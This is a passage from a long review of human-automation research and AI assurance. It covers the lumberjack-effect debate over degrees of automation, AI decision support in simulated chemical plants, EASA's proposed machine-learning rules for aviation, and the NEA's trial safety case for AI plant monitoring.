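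Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested the theory in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. To be included, an experiment had to compare degrees of automation and measure performance on the automated task, along with either performance after an unexpected automation failure or situation awareness beforehand. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell. But situation awareness also fell, and performance was worse when the automation failed.

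The researchers ranked the degrees of automation in each study and used Kendall's tau to compare the ranks with the results. Tau is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they show no relationship. The researchers gave two results different ranks only if the difference was statistically significant, so a zero can mean either that automation had no effect or that the study was too small to detect one.

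Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Halden, doubted that the theory applied to complex work. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies used people other than students. In one of the four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise, and more automation went with worse routine performance (a tau of −0.82). Another, with air traffic controllers, had a tau of zero for all six outcomes. In a study of airline pilots, automation helped routine performance, the only outcome with a result.

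These studies offer little support for the lumberjack effect among professionals, but they are also weak evidence against it. There are few of them, not all of them measured what happened after a failure, and some of the zeros may reflect small samples.

### What the Halden simulators showed

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four simulator studies from the Halden programme, three run in its own laboratory and one at the French utility EDF:

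| Study | Who took part and what the automation did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classification study, 1998 | Experts rated the degree of automation in six scenarios | Calculations from technical data could support almost any rating |
| First procedure experiment | Mostly engineers, working alone with computerised procedures | Routine work became more efficient; no effect on failure handling, awareness or workload |
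| Second procedure experiment, 2002 | Licensed operators used four degrees of procedure automation | Awareness rose; no effect on workload |
| Exploratory study, 2009 | Automation took the plant from cold start-up to 50% power | The expected loss of performance did not appear |

The first procedure experiment is particularly weak evidence that automation does no harm. Its participants did not have to use the computerised procedures, and the published statistics are consistent with a sample of about six people. The slides describe the participants as mostly engineers in one place but as licensed operators in a summary table.

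The 2009 study is harder to dismiss, because the operators had never worked with automation that took control of a whole plant. To find moments when operators had lost track of what the automation was doing, the researchers used performance scores, measures of situation awareness, video, interviews and a process expert who pressed a button whenever the crew seemed to have lost track. They identified 17 probable cases, which specialists then examined in detail. But the experiment also varied staffing, displays and scenario difficulty, so it could not isolate the effect of automation.

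The classification study raises a more basic problem, because a theory about the degree of automation is difficult to use in design if experts can't agree on the degree. A researcher can define three distinct degrees in a laboratory, but in a plant, controllers, interlocks and automatic sequences operate together, and the amount they do changes with the scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning tried counting automatic actions, measuring how long they lasted and subtracting the operators' manual work, but could not reproduce the experts' ratings.

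*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the second procedure experiment, which became the centre of the dispute. Licensed crews carried out realistic test procedures on a pressure-relief system in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. They worked either manually or with software that provided one of three degrees of automation. In some runs, a valve failed to close.

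Situation awareness rose as automation increased, although the theory predicted that it would fall. The effect was large but only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failed valve. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

### Was it a proper test?

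Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections. The most important is that the valve failed but the procedure software did not. The theory is about what happens when the automation stops working or gives bad advice, such as a wrong step. Software that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so a good result would not contradict the theory.

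They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important different readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, knew what a relief valve was for but believed that theirs had closed. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the measure in 2018 because it detected differences between scenarios and had worked well in another Halden experiment. Those results suggest that it measures something real, but not necessarily the knowledge that a crew would lose.

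The operators' own ratings were less favourable to automation. Their answers about the difficulties of being out of the loop followed the lumberjack pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning marked this result as support for the model in their 2018 slides, but gave the ratings little weight in their paper because the performance measures showed no effect. Operators can be wrong about their own performance, but they may also notice a difficulty before it leads to an error.

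Wickens and colleagues also questioned whether eight crews in each condition were enough. If eight crews each worked under two conditions, a simple comparison would have only about a 23% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The actual design was more complicated, so this figure is only a rough guide, but a study with so few crews could miss a moderate effect.

The last objection was that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation helped crews in normal work but made them perform worse during a failure.

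In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. Their strongest argument is still the lack of evidence from professionals, which Wickens and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback of the meta-analysis. Anyone who uses the theory to choose a design for a nuclear plant should bear the burden of proof.

The Halden result supports the conclusion that computerised procedures need not make crews worse at handling a plant fault while the software is working, but it does not show that licensed crews are safe from the lumberjack effect. To test that directly, researchers would have to give licensed crews software that occasionally recommends a wrong step, and compare the results across degrees of automation.

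The debate has since moved to what counts as an automation failure. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson examined several airline accidents and proposed a classification of failures. Cooke argued in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* for including the whole system of people and machines. The definition matters in cases like the 737 MAX, where MCAS moved the stabiliser as programmed but used a false sensor reading. An experiment that only switches the automation off would not reproduce that situation.

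### Testing AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

More recent experiments have tested AI advice on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues divided 92 people into four groups of 23. Most participants were chemical engineering master's students, and their average age was 25. The first group had an ordinary alarm display. The second had a display that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had all of this plus AI advice. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of each addition.

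Each participant faced three problems. In the first, automatic pressure control failed in the methanol tank, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the third, there was an alarm flood as the reactor began to overheat. The participant could not fix the cause from the control room and had to prevent a shutdown until the 18th minute, when a field operator was assumed to have fixed it.

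*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two parts of the AI. The first is a diagram of causes, decisions and outcomes that experts built partly from the plant's physical equations. The second uses reinforcement learning, improving by trying actions in the simulated plant and observing the results. Together they detect a deviation and recommend a response, including specific values for the controls.

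Abbas and colleagues compared people with and without this support, using data from 47 participants. They report that it improved performance and reduced workload. In the abstract they also report that it increased situation awareness, but in the introduction they warn that it may reduce awareness and lead people to rely on the system too much. They measured awareness with both a questionnaire, in which people rate their own, and a more direct method. People can feel better informed because the software has given them a clear answer, even if they know less about the plant.

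Abbas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012), in which 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time to decide when a system helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. Such a comparison shows that good advice can help inexperienced people, but it cannot measure over-reliance unless some of the advice is wrong.

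### Predicting whether an operator will respond correctly

Amazu and colleagues also tried to predict whether an operator would handle an alarm correctly. Eye trackers and brain-wave caps can provide clues, but operators may find them intrusive. The researchers used records that a plant's control system could already collect, such as how quickly operators switched to manual control, which procedures and displays they opened, and how they silenced or acknowledged alarms.

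The researchers first used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to choose the most useful measures. They then put these into a Bayesian network, which represents how the measures depend on each other and can predict the outcome even if some data are missing. Some of the measures predicted the outcome.

Some of the measures would be difficult to use in real time. In the first problem, response time ran from the start of the fault until the participant's last adjustment of the nitrogen valve, and nobody knows which adjustment is the last until the episode is over. Response time can therefore help explain a failure, but a supervisor would get it too late to prevent one.

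The performance grades also need care because they are relative. Amazu and colleagues rated participants "optimal" if their recovery time was in the fastest quarter, "good" if it was in the next quarter and "poor" otherwise. About half would therefore be "poor" even if everyone recovered quickly enough to keep the plant safe. A separate scale, from a safe outcome to a tank implosion or an overheated reactor, is more relevant to safety.

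Abbas and colleagues report 95.8% accuracy in predicting outcomes with a hidden Markov model, which infers a person's or plant's unseen state from a sequence of observations. As with the Halden alarm filter, accuracy alone can mislead if one outcome is much more common than the other. Control-room operators would need to know how many failures the model predicted, how early it predicted them and how many false warnings it gave.

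The researchers suggest that such a system could eventually intervene when it predicts that a person is likely to fail, and ask for approval to automate the recovery. But it would request approval just when it had classified the operator as overloaded. An overloaded operator may accept the proposal without checking it, which would make the approval nearly useless as a safeguard.

Other researchers are trying to predict situation awareness itself. In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) used 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2007 to 2021. They identified 11 factors that affect awareness and modelled how it changes over time. Training quality and stress had the most influence. A neural network then predicted operators' ratings of their own awareness, with an average error of 13.8%.

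The researchers compared the predictions with results from simulated steam-generator leaks and found no statistically significant difference. This is modest support, because a small comparison can easily miss a real difference. Self-rating is a more serious problem, because an operator who has missed a leak may still feel fully aware of the plant's condition. A model that accurately predicts that operator's confidence would overestimate the operator's actual awareness.

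### What might keep people checking

The 1993 experiment suggests making the automation less reliable every 10 minutes, a remedy no plant would adopt. A more practical alternative is to hand part of the work back to people at intervals. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* cites this as one countermeasure that experiments have already explored, and offers a computer model to explain the decline in monitoring. A monitoring centre could apply the idea by having an analyst diagnose some cases from the raw trends before seeing the software's answer. This would take time, but it would also show how often the analyst and the software disagree.

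The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also finds that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals. Relying on a second person to catch a bad recommendation is therefore risky, especially if both people see the same display.

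Practice with automation that works may reinforce the habit of not checking. Training with deliberate failures instead gives people direct experience of the software being wrong. The instructor has to vary the failures, since trainees who always see the same bad diagnosis may learn to recognise that one case without checking anything else. Trainees also need examples in which the software is right and the sensor is wrong, or they may learn simply to reject the software's advice.

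An airline simulator study gives some indication of what to teach. *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities Regarding System Failures* presented ten crews with an unexpected failure and compared how they diagnosed and managed it with how well they flew. Crews that showed certain skills in system knowledge, procedures, teamwork and attitude towards automation performed much better than crews that lacked them. The comparison does not prove that teaching these skills would have improved the weaker crews, who may have differed in other ways.

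Explanations are another possible remedy. Wickens illustrates the benefits of automation transparency with an experiment on an imperfect aid for resolving conflicts between aircraft. A transparent aid shows the controller more of how it reached its recommendation. An explanation or a displayed confidence level is most useful if it helps people distinguish good advice from bad, and a displayed confidence of 95% in a wrong diagnosis could make matters worse.

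A test therefore has to count how much good advice people reject, as well as how much bad advice. Suppose software gives 100 recommendations, five of them wrong. Without an explanation, participants follow all the good advice and catch one error. With an explanation, they catch four errors but also reject 20 good recommendations. The explanation has made them more suspicious, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a delay or a wrong action would do.

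### How far the results apply to a working plant

Students are easier to recruit than licensed operators, so researchers can test enough of them to detect small effects. But students don't have an operator's knowledge of what a reading should look like or years of experience with a particular system. An operator may be quicker to see that a diagnosis makes no sense, but may also have more reason to trust software that has been right for years.

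The NRC has tried to measure the gap between novices and experts. Its researchers ran three large experiments with novices on tasks from nuclear control rooms, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator to check the findings. The NRC also draws on controlled experiments with licensed operators at Halden and on a database of training scenarios. Using the same tasks with both groups is the most useful part of this programme, because it can show which findings from novices hold for experts.

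Frequent failures are a bigger problem for studies of complacency. In Amazu and colleagues' first two test problems, the fault began 60 seconds after the start, so participants had little time to become complacent and probably expected something to go wrong. Even in an experiment with a longer wait, participants learn from the first failure that the automation can fail. Later failures in the same session no longer surprise them, so averaging responses to all the failures can hide how people respond to the first one.

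Laboratory experiments may underestimate the complacency that develops over years, because they are short. The 1993 participants spent two hours with the automation, while an operator who works 1,800 hours a year may never see a particular system fail. In Singh, Tiwari and Singh's study of how training affects complacency among 120 non-pilots, the longer training condition lasted only an hour.

Other differences could lead laboratory experiments to overestimate complacency. Participants usually work alone and know that a missed malfunction will harm nobody, whereas licensed operators have colleagues, procedures, independent alarms and a strong reason to care about the result. No simple correction can convert a laboratory detection rate into an expected control-room rate.

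Plants could learn more from the simulator training that operators already do. An instructor could occasionally introduce a wrong diagnosis, a hidden alarm or a drifting sensor into an ordinary session, without telling the crew what to expect. Over several years, a group of plants could record many crews' first encounters with each type of failure. The crews would still know they were in a simulator, but the results would come from the people who will use the software, working as a crew with their own procedures.

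## Europe's proposed rules for machine learning in aviation

In November 2025 EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, proposed its first rules on artificial intelligence. They cover the evidence a company should provide before machine-learning software helps a pilot, an air traffic controller or a maintenance engineer with work that affects safety. Aviation already has detailed software standards, but the people who wrote them expected a programmer to decide what each line of code does.

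### How ordinary aircraft software gains approval

Engineers first decide how much harm a failure could do. Under ARP4754B, the industry standard for developing aircraft and their systems, they rate the worst effect of each function's failure and use the rating to choose a development assurance level. Software developers then follow DO-178C, which sets more objectives at the more serious levels:

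| Worst effect of a failure | Level | DO-178C objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Every condition that can change a decision |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | 26 | No set amount |
| No effect on safety | E | 0 | No set amount |

A rule might display a caution if oil pressure stays below 40 psi for five seconds. The developers break the rule down into detailed requirements, write code for each one and record which lines implement which requirement. Testers try pressures of 39 and 41 psi and durations of four and six seconds, then measure which code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains unrequested code.

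With machine learning, engineers can still rate the harm and write requirements for the whole system, but they can't trace those requirements down to every part of the model. A neural network that estimates engine wear might contain 100,000 weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can say which requirement any one weight serves. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many of aviation's technical standards, identifies this as a gap in current certification. People also can't directly understand the design that training produces.

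Measuring test coverage doesn't help much either. A typical network does the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can run nearly all of its code yet show little about how it will handle other inputs. Retraining can change every weight, so engineers can't limit retesting to the part they meant to change.

### Who decides at each AI level

EASA worked out its approach in a series of concept papers before proposing rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, bases the work on Issue 02 of the concept paper, published in March 2024. In that issue, EASA sorts applications by how much authority the software has:

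| Level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | The person decides and acts; the software supplies information |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | The person decides and acts; the software helps to choose a decision or action |
| 2A: cooperation, and 2B: collaboration | The software may decide and act, but the person oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | The software decides and acts while a person monitors it remotely |
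| 3B: unsupervised automation | The software decides and acts without the person |

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for software that collects and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

At Level 2 the person remains accountable for the operation even when the software makes the decision. This keeps the legal position simple but relies on the kind of supervision that people performed poorly in complacency experiments when they had other tasks.

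Accounts differ on when these levels will arrive. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, reported that EASA expected human-AI teaming this decade. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, says that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. Both put full autonomy at about 2050.

### What learning assurance covers

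EASA defines learning assurance as the planned activities that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The machine-learned component must meet its requirements, work on data not used to train it and remain robust.

Developers start with the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system will work. From it they derive an operational design domain for the machine-learning part, which gives the range of each input and how often different values occur. The data has to cover combinations of inputs as well as each input's range. If six inputs each have five bands, there are 15,625 combinations. A set of 100,000 flights averages about six per combination, but most flights will fall into the common combinations, leaving many others empty. Some empty combinations are impossible in practice, and the developers have to decide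 which of the rest matter.

In an ordinary project, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests, which they draw as a V. EASA uses a W, because developers must verify the model once after training and again after they install it:

1. Developers write requirements for the learned part, including its design domain.
2. They collect, check and label the data, and keep separate sets for training, tuning and testing.
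3. They choose a type of model and train it.
4. They test the trained model on data it has not seen.
5. They convert it to run on the real computer, perhaps with less precise arithmetic.
6. They test the converted version to confirm that it still behaves as it should.
7. They check the data and the learning process independently, then test the learned part against its original requirements.

The fourth step has to show that good results will carry over to new data, which researchers call generalisation. Suppose a finished model is wrong on a share e of n test cases. If the cases are independent and resemble those in service, its true error rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than:

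e + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 test cases, the added margin is 1.2 percentage points. With 100 cases it is 12.

Proving something from the training data alone is much harder, because the model may have memorised them. A classic bound by the statistician Vladimir Vapnik adds this margin to the training error, again with 95% confidence:

√((d × (ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln 80) / n)

Here d is the model's capacity, the largest number of cases it could label in every possible way. With a capacity of 100,000 and a million training cases, the margin is 63 percentage points. The formula therefore does not rule out that a model with no training errors could be wrong more than half the time. Newer methods can give tighter bounds, but regulators are likely to rely mostly on separate test data. Neither formula applies if conditions in service differ from those in the data.

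EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Developers, regulators and accident investigators need detail about how the model works, while users need to know how it reached a result, in terms that suit their job and the time they have. The human-factors guidance also covers how people and software share tasks, the style of the interface, and how to manage human errors and software failures. EASA acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and that people may trust a system too much or too little.

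When developers cannot explain a model well enough to meet all the objectives, EASA expects them to reduce the remaining risk in another way. For example, an independent temperature limit could protect an engine regardless of what the model predicted.

### Limits on danger and on learning in service

In Issue 02, EASA initially accepts supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only up to level C on aircraft. It accepts unsupervised learning only up to level D, because methods for producing the evidence are less mature. The level D limit could affect many anomaly detectors. For example, GE's helicopter software learned from unlabelled data, so a similar system that needed a development level could go no higher than D.

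Designers of ordinary systems can sometimes give a component a lower assurance level because another component protects against its failure. For now, EASA does not allow that reduction within the machine-learning part of a system.

The cap also depends on people rating the harm correctly. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", partly because of its assumptions about how pilots would respond. That rating normally corresponds to level C, so a cap at C would not have caught the mistake.

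EASA told Halldale that safety-related systems may not keep learning while in use. Developers must train them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change. Otherwise the model in service would gradually diverge from the one the developers tested. However, a fixed model can become less accurate as engines age or an airline changes its routes, so organisations have to define performance measures, watch for deviations and keep records.

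Regulators will need to rule on some borderline cases. For example, certain helicopter systems set their thresholds from each gearbox's first readings after installation, so the basic software stays the same but part of its behaviour depends on new data. A regulator could reasonably treat this as ordinary calibration if the developer defines the procedure and tests it in advance, including on a badly assembled gearbox.

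### An engine tool for maintenance engineers

In a hypothetical example, an airline with 200 engines uses a tool to detect engine wear. After each flight, a neural network on a ground computer takes the thrust, air temperature, airport altitude and shaft speeds recorded at take-off, and predicts how hot a healthy engine's exhaust should be. A worn engine usually runs hotter for the same thrust, so the tool flags an engine if its measured exhaust temperature stays above the prediction for several flights. A maintenance engineer then decides whether to inspect it with a borescope, a small camera on a probe.

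The tool is Level 1A, or 1B if it also recommends the inspection. It isn't Level 0, because the engineer uses the result to make a decision. It counts as supervised learning because the measured exhaust temperature is the correct answer during training, even though nobody has labelled the engines as healthy or worn. An autoencoder doing a similar job would probably count as unsupervised and be subject to the lower cap.

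The tool may not need formal qualification, because EASA says qualification may be unnecessary if someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output. A borescope inspection does that for each flag. Engines that the tool doesn't flag would not get this check, so the airline would also have to continue its normal inspections. If the airline wanted to skip some of those inspections when there was no flag, it would be asking for airworthiness credit and would need much stronger evidence.

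For a tool that does need assurance, the evidence would include:

| Subject | Evidence for this tool |
|---|---|
| Design domain | Engine model and build, thrust range, weather, airport altitude, and the sensors that must be working |
| Data | Flights that represent those conditions, and inspection findings that confirm which engines were worn |
| Generalisation | Detection and false-flag rates on engines left out of training, with margins of error |
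| Robustness | Results with noisy, missing and drifting sensor readings |
| Implementation | Proof that the installed version performs like the one the developers tested |
| Explanation | Measured and predicted temperatures over time, and a warning when a flight is outside the design domain |
| Human factors | Trials in which engineers receive some wrong flags and the tool misses some worn engines |
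| Use in service | Records of flags, inspection findings, and faults that people found without a flag |

Developers should separate the training and test data by engine, not just by flight. Otherwise the network may learn the characteristics of individual engines and score well only because it is tested on the same engines. Confirmed faults are likely to be the scarcest evidence. If the tool detects 36 of 40 worn engines in the test set, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could be as low as about 79% at 95% confidence. Adding a million flights by healthy engines would not raise that lower limit.

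### Alerting the pilot or scheduling the work

The same prediction could feed an alert in the cockpit, or the tool could book the inspection itself. EASA treats the software's authority and the harm that it could do as separate questions:

| | Flags to engineer | Alerts pilot | Books inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI level | 1A or 1B | 1A or 1B | 2A, if the engineer can see and cancel every booking |
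| Time to check | Hours or days | Seconds or minutes | Until the booking takes effect |
| Main danger | A missed fault, if nobody else is looking | Shutting down or reducing power on a healthy engine | Accepting a wrong booking, or a decision not to book |
| Extra evidence | None | Crew trials with other alerts present | Trials of whether engineers notice and correct bad decisions |

If the alert goes to the cockpit, the pilot still decides what to do, so the AI level need not change, but a false alert could now cause harm within minutes. The same software would monitor both engines of a twin-engined aircraft, so a single error could produce false alerts for both. If the safety assessment rated that failure as hazardous or catastrophic, the tool would exceed EASA's initial cap. Its designers might then restrict it to a low-priority message after landing.

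The scheduling version has more authority but may be less dangerous, because an unnecessary inspection mostly costs money. A tool that can also postpone inspections is riskier, because it could leave a worn engine in service without the engineer deciding to. If the engineer sees only a monthly summary, nobody can override individual decisions in time, and the arrangement would no longer be Level 2. The airline could test the engineer's oversight by occasionally creating a wrong booking and seeing whether anyone catches it before mechanics start work.

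### The rules in October 2026

EASA published the current proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. A second proposal will connect the general specifications to the rules for particular parts of aviation. The terms of reference list 17 sets of rules for amendment, including those on continuing airworthiness, which cover maintenance.

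Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date for the second proposal. EASA's September conference paper doesn't mention it and gives no results from the first consultation. A company with an engine tool can therefore see the kind of evidence EASA wants, but not exactly how it will fit into maintenance rules.

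In the meantime, EASA can write special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design when existing rules don't cover it. In its May 2023 AI roadmap, EASA said it was already using special conditions to apply the concept papers to certification projects. Similarly, the UK CAA's special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* describes the current specifications for small aeroplanes as inadequate for machine learning.

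EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), this issue adds Level 3 applications, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules or knowledge instead of learning from data.

SAE International and EUROCAE are also writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, to fill the gap in ARP4754 and DO-178. The first issue will cover only supervised models trained offline, up to assurance level C on aircraft. For air traffic systems, the 2025 draft allowed one level higher than EASA's Issue 02, so a developer could follow the standard and still exceed EASA's limit.

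SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists 31 December 2026. The first issue leaves out human factors, which EUROCAE plans to address in a separate report with the same target date. The main standard will therefore give developers of engine tools no guidance on whether engineers will notice a wrong flag.

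The FAA has moved more cautiously. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, sets principles but no timetable for approving particular uses. According to Airways, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and wants to introduce the technology gradually. It also wants people to treat AI as a tool, not a person, so that accountability stays clear.

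Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA expected to issue a policy statement in late 2024 telling applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss certification early. This would let FAA specialists review each unusual project but leave developers less sure what evidence will be enough. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on US research that ended in September 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently.

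### The AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, reject or override that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. This is a modest aim, since research suggests that training and instructions do not prevent the bias.

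The act leaves aviation products mainly to aviation law, so aircraft makers don't have to comply with Article 14 directly. But the European Commission must take the act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA's 2025 proposal is intended to meet that obligation.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, added this duty to seven more articles of the main aviation safety regulation. It also delayed the AI Act's high-risk requirements until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and until 2 December 2027 for the other main group of high-risk uses. The provisions that link the AI Act to aviation law already apply, so the Commission must consider Article 14 now, although any binding details for aviation will come from the Commission's own rules.

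The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. Software used solely for convenience or for non-safety aspects of performance doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If the engine tool's stated purpose is to prevent engine failures, it is probably a safety component. A vendor should not be able to avoid that classification by calling it a fuel-saving tool if the airline relies on it to find dangerous wear.

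### Objections, and EASA's replies

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, objects to giving AI even limited authority over safety-critical operations. It wants only people to make decisions and opposes "black box" systems whose workings nobody can understand or trace. In Halldale's article, which reports these objections, EASA replies that it limits how critical the first systems can be and bars them from learning in service. These limits address part of the danger, but the disagreement over authority remains because EASA allows Level 2 software to decide and act under supervision.

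ECA also wants AI to meet the same standards as other aircraft systems, and EASA agrees that the required level of safety shouldn't fall. However, a learned model can't meet every step of DO-178C, so the substitute evidence needs to be equally convincing. For a detector with 40 confirmed faults in its test set, that evidence isn't yet as convincing as the tests of a simple pressure limit.

EASA has become more cautious about generalisation. Aviation Today (2021) quoted an early paper in which EASA wrote of "providing guarantees" that a model would perform adequately on unseen data. In Issue 02, EASA refers instead to an adequate level of confidence. This is more realistic, but applicants and regulators must still agree on how much confidence is adequate. EASA also points to Machine Learning Application Approval, a project under the EU's Horizon Europe research programme that worked on practical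 methods for testing generalisation, data coverage and robustness.

Developers have also asked for more help with the steps in between. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into evidence about its learned part. It pays particular attention to tracing the operational domain through to the neural network. For the engine tool, "works in hot weather" has to become a temperature range, then a set of flights, then a test result. If the set of flights leaves out hot take-offs from high airports, excellent test results won't reveal the omission.

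EASA's definition of explainability requires explanations to be understandable, reliable and relevant, but an explanation could be understandable and relevant without improving anyone's decisions. For the engine tool, the trials with wrong flags would directly test whether explanations improve decisions.

The cost of following the rules is hard to judge until airlines and manufacturers have used them. EASA addresses cost through proportionality, setting lighter requirements for low-risk uses so that they can advance faster. This should help with an advisory engine tool, since much of the evidence would come from records the airline already keeps. Confirming that engines the tool did not flag are healthy costs more, because mechanics have to inspect them. Airlines will collect that evidence anyway if they keep their scheduled inspections, but they will have to pay for it before they can save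 money by dropping them.

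## The nuclear regulators' trial safety case for AI monitoring

EASA's proposals concentrate on evidence about the learned component, while nuclear regulators have put more emphasis on what happens in the rest of the plant when that component is wrong. In October 2025, about 30 regulators, plant operators, vendors and technologists met in Toronto to work on the safety case for a hypothetical AI that monitors a plant's sensors. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

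The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, organised the meeting with EPRI and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Regulators and research institutes from Canada, France, Japan, Korea, Spain, the UK and the US support the wider project. NEA's *International RegLab Project* describes it as four exercises between March 2025 and August 2027. Each exercise, or RegLab, is a regulatory sandbox in which regulators and companies work through a realistic but hypothetical use of a new technology before anyone applies for permission to use it.

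Sefta and Smeatham (2025), in *International Regulatory Sandbox*, stress that a sandbox is not a short cut through existing processes, a way to change regulations permanently or an endorsement of a particular technology. It does not grant approval, so a plant that wanted such a monitor would still have to satisfy its own regulator. Acceptance in one country would not guarantee acceptance in another, as the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC point out in a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024).

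### Four uses for one monitor

The hypothetical AI would take live data from a large number of sensors and flag behaviour that departs from normal operation. NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* lists four aims for it. The likely effects of a missed fault differ a good deal between them:

| Aim | Likely effect if the AI misses a fault |
|---|---|
| Detect faults early | The plant still has the alarms and inspections it had before |
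| Track the plant's changing level of risk | Staff may think the risk is lower than it is |
| Schedule maintenance according to risk | A worn part may stay in service without an inspection |
| Justify running closer to operating limits | The fault begins with less margin left |

Early detection adds to a plant's existing safeguards, but the other aims can weaken them, because staff may rely on the AI's reports to inspect less or leave a smaller margin. The same software could therefore need much stronger evidence for those aims than for early detection.

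The joint paper similarly sorts AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how much autonomy the AI has. If a failure could be serious but people have time to verify the output, the regulators expect a robust verification process, because an unnoticed error could still affect safety. If people have no time to verify it, either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to limit the harm. Maintenance scheduling belongs in the first group. Advice to operate closer to a limit could belong in either, depending on how fast a fault develops.

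### What the safety case has to establish

The RegLab participants developed the use case from a problem statement and wrote a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards (controls on nuclear material) and environmental protection. They examined these over two workshops, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) sets out three main claims from a separate British exercise, which used the format of claims, arguments and evidence common in nuclear safety cases. ONR did not write them for the RegLab monitor, but they show what an argument for it would need:

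| Claim | What it would mean for the monitor | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are sufficiently defined | Engineers state which departures it must flag, how soon, and how many false alerts are tolerable | Nobody can list every abnormal condition |
| The system meets them initially | It performs well on data from outside its training, including confirmed faults | Confirmed faults are scarce |
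| The system meets them in the future | Staff watch for changes in the data and test each new version | Equipment ages, and technicians replace sensors |

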